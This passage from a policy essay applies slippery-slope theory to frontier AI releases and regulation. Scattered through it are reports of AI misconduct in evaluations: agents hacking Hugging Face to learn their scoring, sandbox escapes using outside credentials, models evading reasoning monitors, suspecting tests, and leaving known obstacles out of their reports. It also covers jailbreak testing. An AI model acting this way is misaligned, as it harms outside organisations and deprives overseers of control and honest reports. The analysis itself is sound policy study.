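In company decisions, customers and investors take the place of voters, and their influence depends on how much they spend or invest. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model the attackers used. If a legislature had made the company's decisions, the hospital's patients could have voted for its members.

| Mechanism | In a company | Reason |
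|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Survives | The company keeps the savings, so no voters have to change sides |
| Enforcement-need | Changes | Managers can drop a flouted rule as easily as tighten it, unless a government or customer insists |
| Equality | Mostly drops out | Companies may usually treat customers differently, and those left out can complain or leave |
| Attitude-altering | Changes | Staff take an uneventful release, rather than a law, as evidence of safety |
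| Small-change tolerance | Changes | The company pays people to review each step, but they may compare it only with the last one |
| Political-power | Changes | A brings in customers, revenue and staff who favour B |
| Political momentum | Mostly drops out | A chief executive doesn't have to guess who would win a vote |

### When managers stick with a bad decision

Volokh's persistence heuristic depends partly on voters who admire politicians for not giving up. Organisational psychologists have found that people may persist even without such an audience, a tendency they call escalation of commitment.

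In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played an executive allocating research money between a company's two divisions. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen. All the students then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the averages for the other groups ranged from roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

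We can't learn much about AI companies from students spending imaginary money, but there is also some evidence from real managers. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks over nine years in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997). When senior managers left, the banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. We would expect this pattern if the people who had approved the loans were reluctant to admit that the loans had failed, although banks in trouble may replace their managers anyway.

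This reverses Schauer's worry about later decision-makers, since at the banks it may have taken somebody new to correct an earlier mistake.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986, rubber seals in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, and each time they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight. They came to expect damage that the original design didn't allow for. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved mostly followed the rules.

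Unlike Volokh's rationally ignorant voters, these engineers were experts who had studied the problem closely. The shuttle's 24 safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A few uneventful releases of an AI model are similarly poor evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

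Vaughan studied one case, which people remember because it ended badly. Other organisations have presumably grown used to warning signs that were in fact harmless. To show the same process in an AI company, we would need to find a warning sign that the company once treated as a reason to stop and later accepted without better protection or a better understanding of the risk.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

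Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 after the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make that model generally available. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and hoped to offer models of the same class more widely once the safeguards were good enough.

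On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic declared these safeguards robust enough in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

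| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations | Anthropic | Flaws the model had found |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public | Anthropic | Internal and outside attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| 12 June | Suspension | US government | A report by Amazon researchers of a way round the safeguards |
| 30 June and 1 July | Government lifts the controls, then Anthropic restores access | Both | A new classifier and government tests |
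| September and November | Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | Anthropic | For 5.2, tests by the company and three outside organisations |

In tests before the June release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get round the safeguards for almost any request, and didn't find one. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic went ahead because it thought any remaining jailbreak would be slow and expensive enough for it to detect and stop.

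The safeguards were probably almost finished on 2 June. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and outside testing had been going on for weeks. Even so, the 2 June statement gave little reason to expect a public release the next week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved, in less than three months, from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

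Anthropic may also have relaxed its standard. In June it described its earlier condition as safeguards that would "reliably prevent misuse", but it released Fable 5 on the weaker ground that serious misuse would be difficult and detectable. One change of wording isn't enough to tell whether this is the beginning of normalised deviance or what "reliably" had meant from the start, since Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent every jailbreak.

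For two months after the April release, partners could use the model while Anthropic's staff built the safeguards. But Anthropic could have built them without giving the model to anyone. The case that the limited release led to the public one is therefore fairly weak, especially since Anthropic had announced its goal at the start.

### The suspension and what followed

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Only three days after the launch, Anthropic was already citing the number of users as a reason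 not to reverse it, but this did not persuade the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to the model the next day.

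This resembles an enforcement-need slope, in which someone bypasses a restriction and the company tightens it. Escalation of commitment could explain why Anthropic defended its original approach, since the people who launched the model also had to judge whether the bypass mattered. But outsiders can check whether weaker models find the same flaws, and Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

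Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials will be able to object before those models are released. If they don't object, Anthropic will find the release easier to defend, so the arrangement could slow some releases and speed up others. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

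Customers also influenced the terms, in two cases by objecting to the loss of something they had just been given. *Behold Mythos!* describes their anger that Fable 5 gave worse help with some AI research without notice. Anthropic kept a restriction on such requests but agreed to notify users when it applied. In July, after complaints about its plan to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 from the 8th, it extended their access until the 12th, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

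The next versions were cheaper and less restrictive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic cut by 75% the price of reusing information the model had already processed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted organisations, costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview.

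An earlier step probably did help here. Since June, Anthropic has kept data from Fable and Mythos users for 30 days, partly to find out which blocked requests were harmless. A company that had never released Fable 5 would have had much less of this information. But Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust, which implies that the 55% were all harmless requests. If so, even a cautious person should welcome the change. Someone who doubts the claim would want outsiders to check what the model now answers.

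Anthropic's test results are evidence against normalised deviance. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic was evidently not accepting worse results each time. However, the 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being tested, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If that suspicion keeps growing and the company keeps releasing models on the strength of such tests, this would be a better example of the normalised deviance Vaughan described.

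### GPT-6 Astra in 27 days

OpenAI went from a warning to a release in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

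The company based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's wider slowdown that month to both Astra and an earlier security incident.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and, in a separate test, gained full control of an operating system. It also scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

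OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI still depended on its other defences. In 56% of runs of another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. The rollout began on 3 September, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced cyber work.

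Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the people who made these decisions. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group advised, the company's leaders decided and a board committee oversaw them. Anthropic's policy that year gave the final say to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If those arrangements still hold, mostly the same people took every step within each company, so a change of decision-makers can't explain the sequence. They had also staked their reputations on the earlier steps, and Staw would expect escalation under these conditions.

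The warning of 7 August seems to have made the release harder, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its controls. But earlier releases made it easier, because OpenAI says it has improved its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, and Astra's build on those of GPT-5.6. Releasing a less dangerous model can therefore make it easier to release a more dangerous one.

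OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model designated "Critical" but doesn't forbid its release, so the August designation didn't commit the company to keeping the model private. The designation could still prompt less caution if people at OpenAI get used to it. Evidence of this would be the company releasing its next Critical model after weaker tests, or dismissing a result that would have delayed Astra.

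### AI use inside the company

A company can give its AI more autonomy without releasing anything. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude leads the work and people supervise, a level Anthropic calls AL4.

Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. If the models always gave Claude too much credit, the figures for both months would be inflated, so that bias couldn't easily explain such a large rise. But outsiders would need to rate a sample of the work themselves before they could rely on the 26%.

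METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People still controlled the research. METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much of the work Claude led, so its estimate makes the index more believable but doesn't confirm it. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

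That model had not been released to the public. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. When it released Fable 5, it had to choose a date, publish its evidence and face the government's reaction. A researcher who lets Claude design one more experiment does none of these things. If hundreds of researchers each hand over a little more work, the company's dependence on Claude can grow without anyone deciding how large it should be. Small-change tolerance fits this gradual growth better than it fits the public releases.

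Wider use can also create a need for automated checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

Anthropic has set itself a limit of sorts. It plans to have better security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August it said it hadn't reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was roughly a doubling, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the line. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic could say in good faith either that it has crossed the line or that it hasn't, and it will be tempted to say it hasn't because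 that answer requires less of it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Competition and better technology could explain much of this without any slippery slope. Anthropic forecast in June that rivals would soon have models like Mythos, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only three months later. Anthropic also argues that a pause by one developer would only change who leads. This argument suits a company that wants to keep developing models, but it may still be right.

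Some people doubted that the April restriction was a real first step. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described it as having "elements of a publicity stunt", since a company with the best model could create excitement while it prepared a commercial version. If so, the company was already planning the public release when it imposed the restriction.

OpenAI is a rough comparison. It released Astra widely without first restricting it to partners for two months, so a long limited release is evidently not necessary before a general one. But OpenAI had been watching Anthropic, and the arrival of Fable 5 in June may have made it more willing to release Astra in September. Through competition, one company's first step (A) can lead to another company's second (B).

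The rival explanation seems mostly right about whether the public releases would happen, but less so about when and on what terms. Without the earlier releases, both companies would probably still have launched very capable models, but later or with cruder safeguards that blocked more harmless requests. A delay of a few months could matter a good deal to a hospital that needs time to repair its software.

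The explanation is weaker for AI use inside Anthropic, because the company's earlier use of AI helped improve its models. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, gaining an extra 0.9 years of progress in a year. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of this speed-up, which would be about 0.7 years, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% estimate. If Anthropic had restricted Claude's role in its research in February, the models that made researchers willing to hand over more work by the autumn would probably have arrived later.

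## What makes a first step reduce the pressure for a second

A first step, A, can also make a later step, B, less likely. A may satisfy people who only wanted something done, show people that the policy does harm, or provoke opponents into organising. Its supporters may build a barrier to B into A itself. Anyone who considers only the ways A makes B more likely will therefore overestimate the danger of A.

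Suppose street crime is rising in a town without cameras, and 58% of voters would accept police cameras with face recognition (B), which needs 55% to pass. That 58% includes the 15% of all voters who would be content with plain cameras (A). If the town installs plain cameras, support for B falls to 43%. People who block plain cameras because they fear face recognition may therefore cause the town to adopt it.

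### Public demand as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described this kind of response in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People call for more of a policy when the government provides less than they want, and for less when it provides more. In his model,

demand for more = preferred level − actual level.

Wlezien tested this on American opinion about public spending. When Congress appropriated more for defence, public demand for further increases fell, and the same happened across a set of social programmes.

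A first step reduces demand for a second only if it moves policy further than it moves opinion. Suppose voters on average want a policy at level 60 and it stands at 40, so their demand for more is 20. If the first step raises the policy to 55 and opinion doesn't change, demand falls to 5. But official approval can also change what people want. If the step also raised their preferred level to 70, demand would be 15, and if it raised that level to 80, demand would grow to 25.

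The thermostat effect, in which one policy step reduces public demand for the next, gives little protection against a series of small steps, because people can't react to a change they haven't noticed. It also matters less when the public doesn't make the decision. For example, if a hospital's managers want to save money by sending AI-drafted discharge letters unsigned, the public's satisfaction with signed letters won't stop them.

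### Policies that lose their own support

In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe how a policy can weaken its own support. They call this self-undermining feedback. Civil War pensions had the opposite effect, because they created a lobby for better pensions.

A policy may impose unexpected losses on groups organised enough to fight back. Politicians may draw attention to the losses it causes, because voters tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. New alternatives may also appear, and people who had accepted the policy for lack of a better option then start to ask for a replacement.

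However, people who turn against A don't necessarily turn against B. When a lightly enforced marijuana ban fails, voters who see it fail may repeal it, or they may demand harsher enforcement. Self-undermining feedback helps explain why A becomes unstable, but someone who fears B also needs to know whether people will abandon A or move on to B.

### Barriers that make A safer to accept

When people reject a good first step, A, only because they fear the next one, B, Volokh calls the result a slippery-slope inefficiency. A constitutional right against B can prevent it. The legislator who valued A at 10 expected to lose 20 from the added risk of B. If she thinks the courts would block B 60% of the time, her expected loss falls to 8 and she can support A. A limited right to own guns might therefore help both gun owners and people who want modest gun controls.

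Volokh thinks the US Constitution benefited in this way. Its checks and balances, and later the Bill of Rights, reassured people who feared that a small federal government would become much more powerful. He concedes that the government did become much more powerful, though probably more slowly than it would have otherwise.

A right protects people only as far as they can trust the courts. It can also start a slope in the other direction. If a right to own guns persuades judges and voters that gun ownership deserves more respect, they may later abolish even modest gun controls.

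Volokh's other two barriers are lenient court review of unequal rules and bargains in which both sides gain something. Lenient review restrains only judges, so voters who dislike the inequality can still extend A to everyone. A later legislature could undo a bargain by keeping one half and repealing the other. Volokh leaves open whether interest groups that deal with each other year after year could make more durable bargains than unorganised voters.

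### When the slide moves to the choice of rule

Rizzo and Whitman consider barriers that work mainly by limiting the arguments later decision-makers can use.

| Barrier | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary stopping rule | Courts may not execute a murderer with an IQ of 70 or below | Someone asks why the line isn't at 69 |
| Appeal to a higher standard | Judges read "no vehicles in the park" in light of its purpose, protecting pedestrians | The purpose may be vaguer than the rule |
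| Rule based on a reason | Courts release people from a contract only if someone threatened them physically | A threat to pull out a man's last hair counts, but terrifying mental cruelty doesn't |
| Weaker precedent | An exception in one case doesn't justify the next | Courts may make too few exceptions |
| Presumption | Courts presume intellectual disability at an IQ of 70 or below, unless the prosecutor proves otherwise | Each successful rebuttal may become a precedent |
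| Supermajority or constitutional limit | The US Constitution protects voting from the age of 18 | People reinterpret vague terms instead of amending them |

People who can't win under a stopping rule may try to change it, like the student who wanted a make-up exam. A prosecutor whose defendant has an IQ of 70 can argue that the limit should be 69, and the next prosecutor can argue for 68. If these arguments succeed, the limit itself slides, even though it prevented a slide in individual cases.

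A presumption may hold up better. If the prosecutor argues only that 70 is hardly different from 71, he loses, because he has given no better reason to treat the defendant as able than as disabled. He also has less reason to attack the rule, because he can still win with strong evidence about a particular defendant.

Weakening precedent helps only if we know which error we want to avoid. American courts treat protection for speech as a broad principle and restrictions as narrow exceptions. This makes sense to people who fear censorship, but those who worry that harmful speech gets too much protection would want the opposite.

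Even a very strong barrier may block a slide in only one direction. The Twenty-sixth Amendment stops governments from denying the vote to citizens of 18 or over because of their age, but it doesn't stop a state from letting 17-year-olds vote. The voting age can therefore still move down, although Rizzo and Whitman say that writing it into the Constitution prevents it from sliding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

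Some visible failures by AI agents in 2026 gave their developers reasons to stop. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations.

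Both companies paused some work, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| What stopped | Main reason | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Both resumed, the largest run on 28 August |
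| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Some of Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Security concerns after its own incidents | Some of this work resumed |
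| Initial training of Anthropic's next model, due in November | Time to improve security and alignment | On hold until January at the earliest |

The August measures did not prevent the September incident. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents could escape and reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

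The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

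### Did the incidents change what OpenAI allows?

The incidents seem to have delayed OpenAI's releases more than they restricted them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), held it back over how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so users waited at most about seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

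It is unclear how far OpenAI fixed those faults. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. A similar fault was one reason GPT-6.1 was rejected. In some tests GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but these results don't suggest that OpenAI had become much harder to satisfy.

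GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. The company had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, less than two weeks earlier, according to its *Safety* page.

OpenAI did make a more lasting change to how it trains models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. But once a model is in internal use, employees can still connect it to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. The company has also built Control Room, a system that can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. This makes a pause easier to carry out, though someone still has to order one.

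On a cautious reading, therefore, the incidents changed the conditions for training and delayed one release but did not change the general direction. We can't tell how much of the new security OpenAI would have added anyway as its models improved.

### Making developers prove their case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This resembles Rizzo and Whitman's presumption, because the people who want to continue would have to justify it. But OpenAI describes full safety cases, which set out evidence-based arguments about risk, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI could also lower the standard instead of failing to meet it, as with its Preparedness Framework.

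Outside assessors could make that harder to hide. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

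OpenAI's leaders have also suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold.

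The limits could also change as confidence in safety techniques grows. That is sensible if the techniques have improved, but the slippery slope could then occur when people set the limits rather than when they apply them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce them.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the decision. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes a voluntary 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

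Suppose a developer finishes such a model every 40 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have to use an older model for 14 days in every 40. With a 60-day wait, they could never use the newest one, because the developer would always finish another before the wait ended. The longer wait would slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research, although older models would still help.

### Matching the barrier to the slope

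Volokh suggests the best way to prevent a slide probably depends on the kind of slope. The pairings below follow from how each mechanism works but are largely untested.

| Slope | Barrier that suits it | Barrier that does little |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Something that keeps B expensive or illegal, such as cameras that can't run face recognition | A narrow reason for A, since people who already like B need no new reason |
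| Enforcement-need | An agreement in advance to repeal A if people flout it | A promise never to tighten A, which will look like surrender once people flout it |
| Equality | Lenient court review, or help for those left out | An arbitrary line, since the line is what people resent |
| Attitude-altering | A published narrow reason and an independent evaluation | A bargain in which both sides gain, since people may still take A as evidence |
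| Small-change tolerance | A limit on the total change, or regular reviews of it | A test that each step has to pass separately |
| Political-power | A constitutional limit or supermajority rule, adopted before the new group grows | A sunset clause that the group can get renewed |
| Political momentum | A bargain in which both sides gain | A half-measure, which still looks like a victory |

OpenAI would use safety cases to assess each training run separately. This might stop a dangerous run, but a gradual increase in how much work employees hand over to AI could go unnoticed unless somebody also reviewed the total.

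A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, can help against a political-power slope because it changes which side has to win the next vote. Suppose Congress permits an AI service with no end date. An industry with 41 friendly senators can then block a repeal. If the permission expires after five years, the industry needs 60 votes to renew it, and its opponents need only 41 to let it lapse. The clause would therefore be effective against an industry with 50 friendly senators, but not against one that had won over 60 by the time of the vote. That industry could also use the renewal bill to ask for the second step.

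## The same arguments used against regulating AI

Schauer pointed out that people can often answer a slippery-slope argument with one that runs the other way. If a legislator opposes a modest AI law because it might grow into a harsh one, someone can reply that without the modest law, the next scandal will produce a harsh one anyway. Neither outcome is likely merely because it is possible. The Incidental Economist gives the example that Congress has the legal power to tax incomes at 100%, but nobody there has a reason to do it, so having the power doesn't make such a tax likely.

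California's SB 1047 attracted many such arguments in 2024. According to The Nation (2024), the bill applied only to AI models larger and more expensive than any that then existed. It would have required their developers to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

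Some complaints about the measure were not slippery-slope arguments. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the measure's definition of AI might cover photo editing. In Schauer's terms, this is an objection to breadth, because the problem would exist from the first day the measure applied.

### A regulator with too little to do

The AI policy writer Dean Ball describes a slippery slope in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety paperwork. Ball imagines working there if the feared catastrophes never happen. The staff have little to do and want to prove their value. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The Division holds the safety certificates for the same models, so its staff find fault with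 one and the state sues the developer. Grateful legislators then give the Division more people and wider powers. Ball thinks such officials could "gradually become regulators of downstream AI use more broadly".

This is mainly a political-power slope, because the law creates an agency that gains from a wider law. It also lowers costs, since the unions can use an existing regulator instead of campaigning for a new one. Ball's stated premises, that AI will threaten politically influential groups and that regulators will feel pressure from them, both seem likely. His argument also requires legislators who wanted a narrow law to agree to widen it, although the draft made this less necessary by letting the Division change the threshold for fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular job).

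Ball's readers raised two good objections in the comments on Hyperdimensional. One pointed out that technology companies lobby too, and might persuade the Division to do nothing. Ball agreed this was quite likely, since the companies would be paying for its staff. Another feared that without minimal regulation, politicians would respond to a scandal with something much worse. Ball called this reasonable, but thought there were cheaper precautions than a permanent agency.

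The second disagreement depends partly on how likely a scandal is. Suppose that after a scandal, legislators would pass a sweeping law 50% of the time if no agency existed, and 20% of the time if one did. Suppose also that without a scandal, an agency would grow into a sweeping regulator 15% of the time, and that without a scandal or an agency, there would be no sweeping regulation. If the chance of a scandal is 20%, creating the agency raises the risk of sweeping regulation from 10% to 16%. If the chance is 50%, the agency lowers the risk from 25% to 17.5%. The agency leaves the risk unchanged when the chance of a scandal is one in three.

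### Surveillance and licences

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that worldwide limits on AI could lead to "highly repressive state controls". He reasons that people can copy code easily and do AI research on consumer hardware, so governments would have to watch computing everywhere. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that he used the word "Orwellian" for the surveillance needed to stop developers training frontier systems without a permit.

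His argument describes an enforcement-need slope. It holds only if people evade the limits on machines that inspectors can't easily find, and supporters of the limits prefer surveillance to giving up. The first condition is doubtful for the largest models. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years for that, so inspectors could concentrate on big data centres. But if better methods cut the computing needed for the same abilities by a factor of 1,000, 32 such computers could do it in a year. A limit meant to hold back dangerous abilities would then have to cover far more machines.

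Thierer also predicts that most countries would never agree to a pause, which would leave no worldwide limit to enforce. His two arguments are consistent only if some countries adopt limits and then try to impose them on others, as the United States might with chip location checks. He accepts that some uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with face recognition, may need precautionary rules.

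Critics of licensing fear that it would entrench the dominant AI companies. Technology Liberation Front's *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023) lists an article by Thierer, who warns in its title that a Senate hearing "Opens Door to FDA for Algorithms". The open door is a metaphor, but lobbying could be the mechanism behind it. If complying with a licence costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Licence holders might then lobby for stricter conditions to keep rivals out. This political-power slope depends on their gaining more from weaker competition than they lose by complying.

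No American state has adopted such a licence for frontier models. New York comes closest, since large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they operate there. But its law defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million, so the burden falls on established companies. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that this threshold excludes developers that have raised billions but have little revenue. So far the rules favour newcomers, though a later legislature could lower the threshold.

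### What later laws copied

Other critics worried about imitation. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* warned that California could "drag the entire country towards unpopular tech regulation". After the veto, R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* claimed that SB 1047 would have set a "disastrous precedent". One state's law doesn't bind another, so this slope depends on legislators elsewhere treating the law as evidence of good policy or as a text they can easily reuse.

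| Measure | Outcome | Main contents | Compared with earlier measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Assurance against catastrophe, shutdown ability, audits | |
| RAISE Act, New York, first version | Passed by legislators, June 2025 | Audits, ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Kept some of SB 1047's stronger ideas |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Narrower than SB 1047 |
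| RAISE Act, amended | Signed, March 2026 | Mostly SB 53's wording, with faster incident reports and a new state office | Narrower than the first version, wider in places than SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | The same template, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Wider than SB 53 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Signed, 2026 | Voluntary outside assessments and a register of AI auditors | New, but no duty to have an audit |

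New York did copy California's AI law, though at first this weakened New York's rules. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the act's text with California's, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

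SB 53 gave Hochul the means to change New York's later bill, because it supplied replacement text that another large state had already accepted. She might have demanded cuts anyway. AI companies were lobbying hard, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, she might have copied that instead of SB 53. R Street's fear of imitation was therefore reasonable, even though copying the milder SB 53 helped its side.

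New York also created the best test of Ball's prediction. Its new office can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and the companies it regulates will help pay for it. The law takes effect in January 2027. If teachers later lobby the office to regulate AI tutors and it does, that will be good evidence for the slippery slope Ball predicts.

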